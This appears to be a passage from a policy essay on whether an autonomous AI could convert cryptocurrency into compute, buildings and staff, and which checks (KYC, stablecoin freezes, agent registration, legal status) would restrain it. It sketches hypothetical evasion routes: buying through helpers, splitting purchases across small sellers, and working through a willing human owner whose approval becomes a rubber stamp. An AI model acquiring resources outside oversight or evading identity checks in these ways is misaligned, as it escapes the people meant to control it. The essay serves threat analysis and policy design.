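| $10 billion | 222,000 | About 1.14 million copies for a year | 200 times as much | 227 days |

With $10,000, an AI could run for more than a year and might never meet a financial check. It could pay in coins for model access, data and small jobs. Even if it had to sell everything at a 15% discount, it would still have $8,500. The only check likely to affect it is an identity check by the company that sells it computing time. If that company doesn't ask, the AI's main problem, like any small business's, is earning money before its savings run out.

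Selling $10 million of coins is still easy, and by the square-root law the fall in price would cost about $4,000. But at this scale, large purchases bring identity and source-of-funds checks, so the AI has to buy through other people or spread its spending over many small sellers. If it had earned the coins honestly, the ledger might support its explanation of where they came from, but the exchange would still need a customer to give that explanation. The AI would most likely lose money to helpers and brokers. Two of Qian's helpers went to prison for converting less than $10 million.

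At $10 billion, every check applies. A firm able to sell 222,000 bitcoin would have to know its client, and informal brokers would have to work at full capacity for months and might take $1.5 billion. The whole market would see the coins move, and converting them to stablecoins would expose them to a freeze. Anything the AI bought on this scale would involve a few large companies and probably some governments.

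So a fortune's usefulness to an AI would grow much more slowly than its size. It would still grow, since an AI with $10 billion can spend the first $10 million about as easily as one that has nothing else. But some of the harms that Marino and Juels describe, such as bribery or a bounty for a crime, would cost far less than $10 million. The checks make it hard for an AI to become an industrial power through cryptocurrency alone, but they can't guarantee that an AI with less money is harmless.

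### When a person or company is willing

Everything so far assumes that the AI has to work around people. Suppose instead that Carol, who sold 100 bitcoin for her company, lets an AI run the business. She opens the accounts, signs the contracts and does what the AI recommends. The exchange sees a real company with a real owner and a documented source of funds. The checks aren't designed to find out whose idea a payment was.

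Exchanges ask who ultimately controls a company, but the question is meant to uncover people who hide their control. Carol can truthfully give her own name. She can overrule the AI whenever she likes, so her judgement is now the restraint on it. That restraint may be weak if the AI has made her rich and she has stopped reading what she signs. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that requiring a human to approve every decision often leads the human to approve decisions without scrutiny.

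Willing owners may be easy to find because they can profit. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the money between a self-funding agent and its developer. The agent can keep everything, share one wallet with the developer, or keep its own wallet and pay the developer part of any surplus. They expect the two sharing arrangements to appear first, since developers benefit from them. A developer who shares a wallet with the agent can also stop it by withdrawing the money.

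An AI with a willing owner doesn't need cryptocurrency. It can pay for buildings, chips and employees from a company's bank account, without selling coins at a 15% discount or risking a dishonest broker. The four premises can therefore all be true and still be irrelevant to an AI that people are happy to work for. Coins are most useful to an AI that has no human cooperation, which is also the AI least able to convert them.

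### What would tighten the constraint

Computing time is the one thing an AI can't do without, so its sellers are an obvious place for a check. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American companies that rent out servers to identify their foreign customers. The rule was aimed at foreign hackers, who rented American servers for their attacks and then quickly switched to new ones. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a collection of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as not enacted.

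Export controls have since taken over part of this job. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes conditions on exporting certain older AI chips, including know-your-customer procedures and limits on who may use the chips remotely. In November 2026, the US announced further rules for overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, according to V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*.

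These measures are meant to keep computing power from foreign adversaries, so they mostly concern where a customer is from. An AI renting servers in Ohio through an American company would not be their target. To restrain an AI holder, sellers everywhere would have to ask which legal person is responsible for each large account. A rule limited to large accounts would have little effect on privacy, because few private individuals rent computers on that scale, but it would not cover an AI with only $10,000. Extending it to small accounts would catch more AIs, but it would also take anonymous computing away from people with good reasons to want it, such as a dissident who runs a website.

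Identity checks also create collections of sensitive data. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic described its checks as a way for a small group of users with flagged accounts to appeal. Persona, the company that runs the checks, had already drawn complaints about how it retains data. Geudens's *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* argues that compulsory checks give identity thieves something to steal. His example is the theft of about 1.2 million people's data from a server used by recycling centres in Flanders. Those records didn't come from a bank's identity checks, so the example supports only the general point that large stores of personal data leak. A leaked passport scan would help anyone trying to impersonate its owner, possibly including an AI.

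Issuers of stablecoins could do more without any new checks on customers. Since agents pay mostly in USDC, its issuer, Circle, could cut an agent off from most sellers that use x402 by freezing the agent's funds. However, a tracing error can lead an issuer to freeze the wrong person's money. Marino and Juels suggest a milder measure, in which the issuer asks for evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check, when a payment looks unusual. They add that researchers should study how an AI might trick people into giving that approval.

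A third possibility is to register agents, so that each has a named person or company behind it. Card companies already do something like this for agents that use a cardholder's account. Marino and Juels propose related safeguards, including spending limits and wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's. They want these to apply only to agents, because ordinary cryptocurrency users would object to them. But that requires a way to tell agents from people, which they say is hard on a blockchain. An AI acting for itself would have no reason to register. Sellers could refuse unregistered agents, but then human customers would have to prove they are human, which would again reduce their privacy. The cost of registering would also burden small developers much more than large companies.

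Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine one or require it to carry insurance. This would make it easier to compensate victims but could also weaken the first premise, because an agent with legal status might be able to open an account in its own name. They warn that people could use such an agent to escape blame for harm they had arranged. They would therefore still hold liable anyone who materially helps to deploy an agent or benefits from it, especially if the required safeguards are missing. Of all these measures, this one is the most likely to matter to Carol, because she would pass every identity check but might read the AI's documents more carefully if she could be held liable for signing them.
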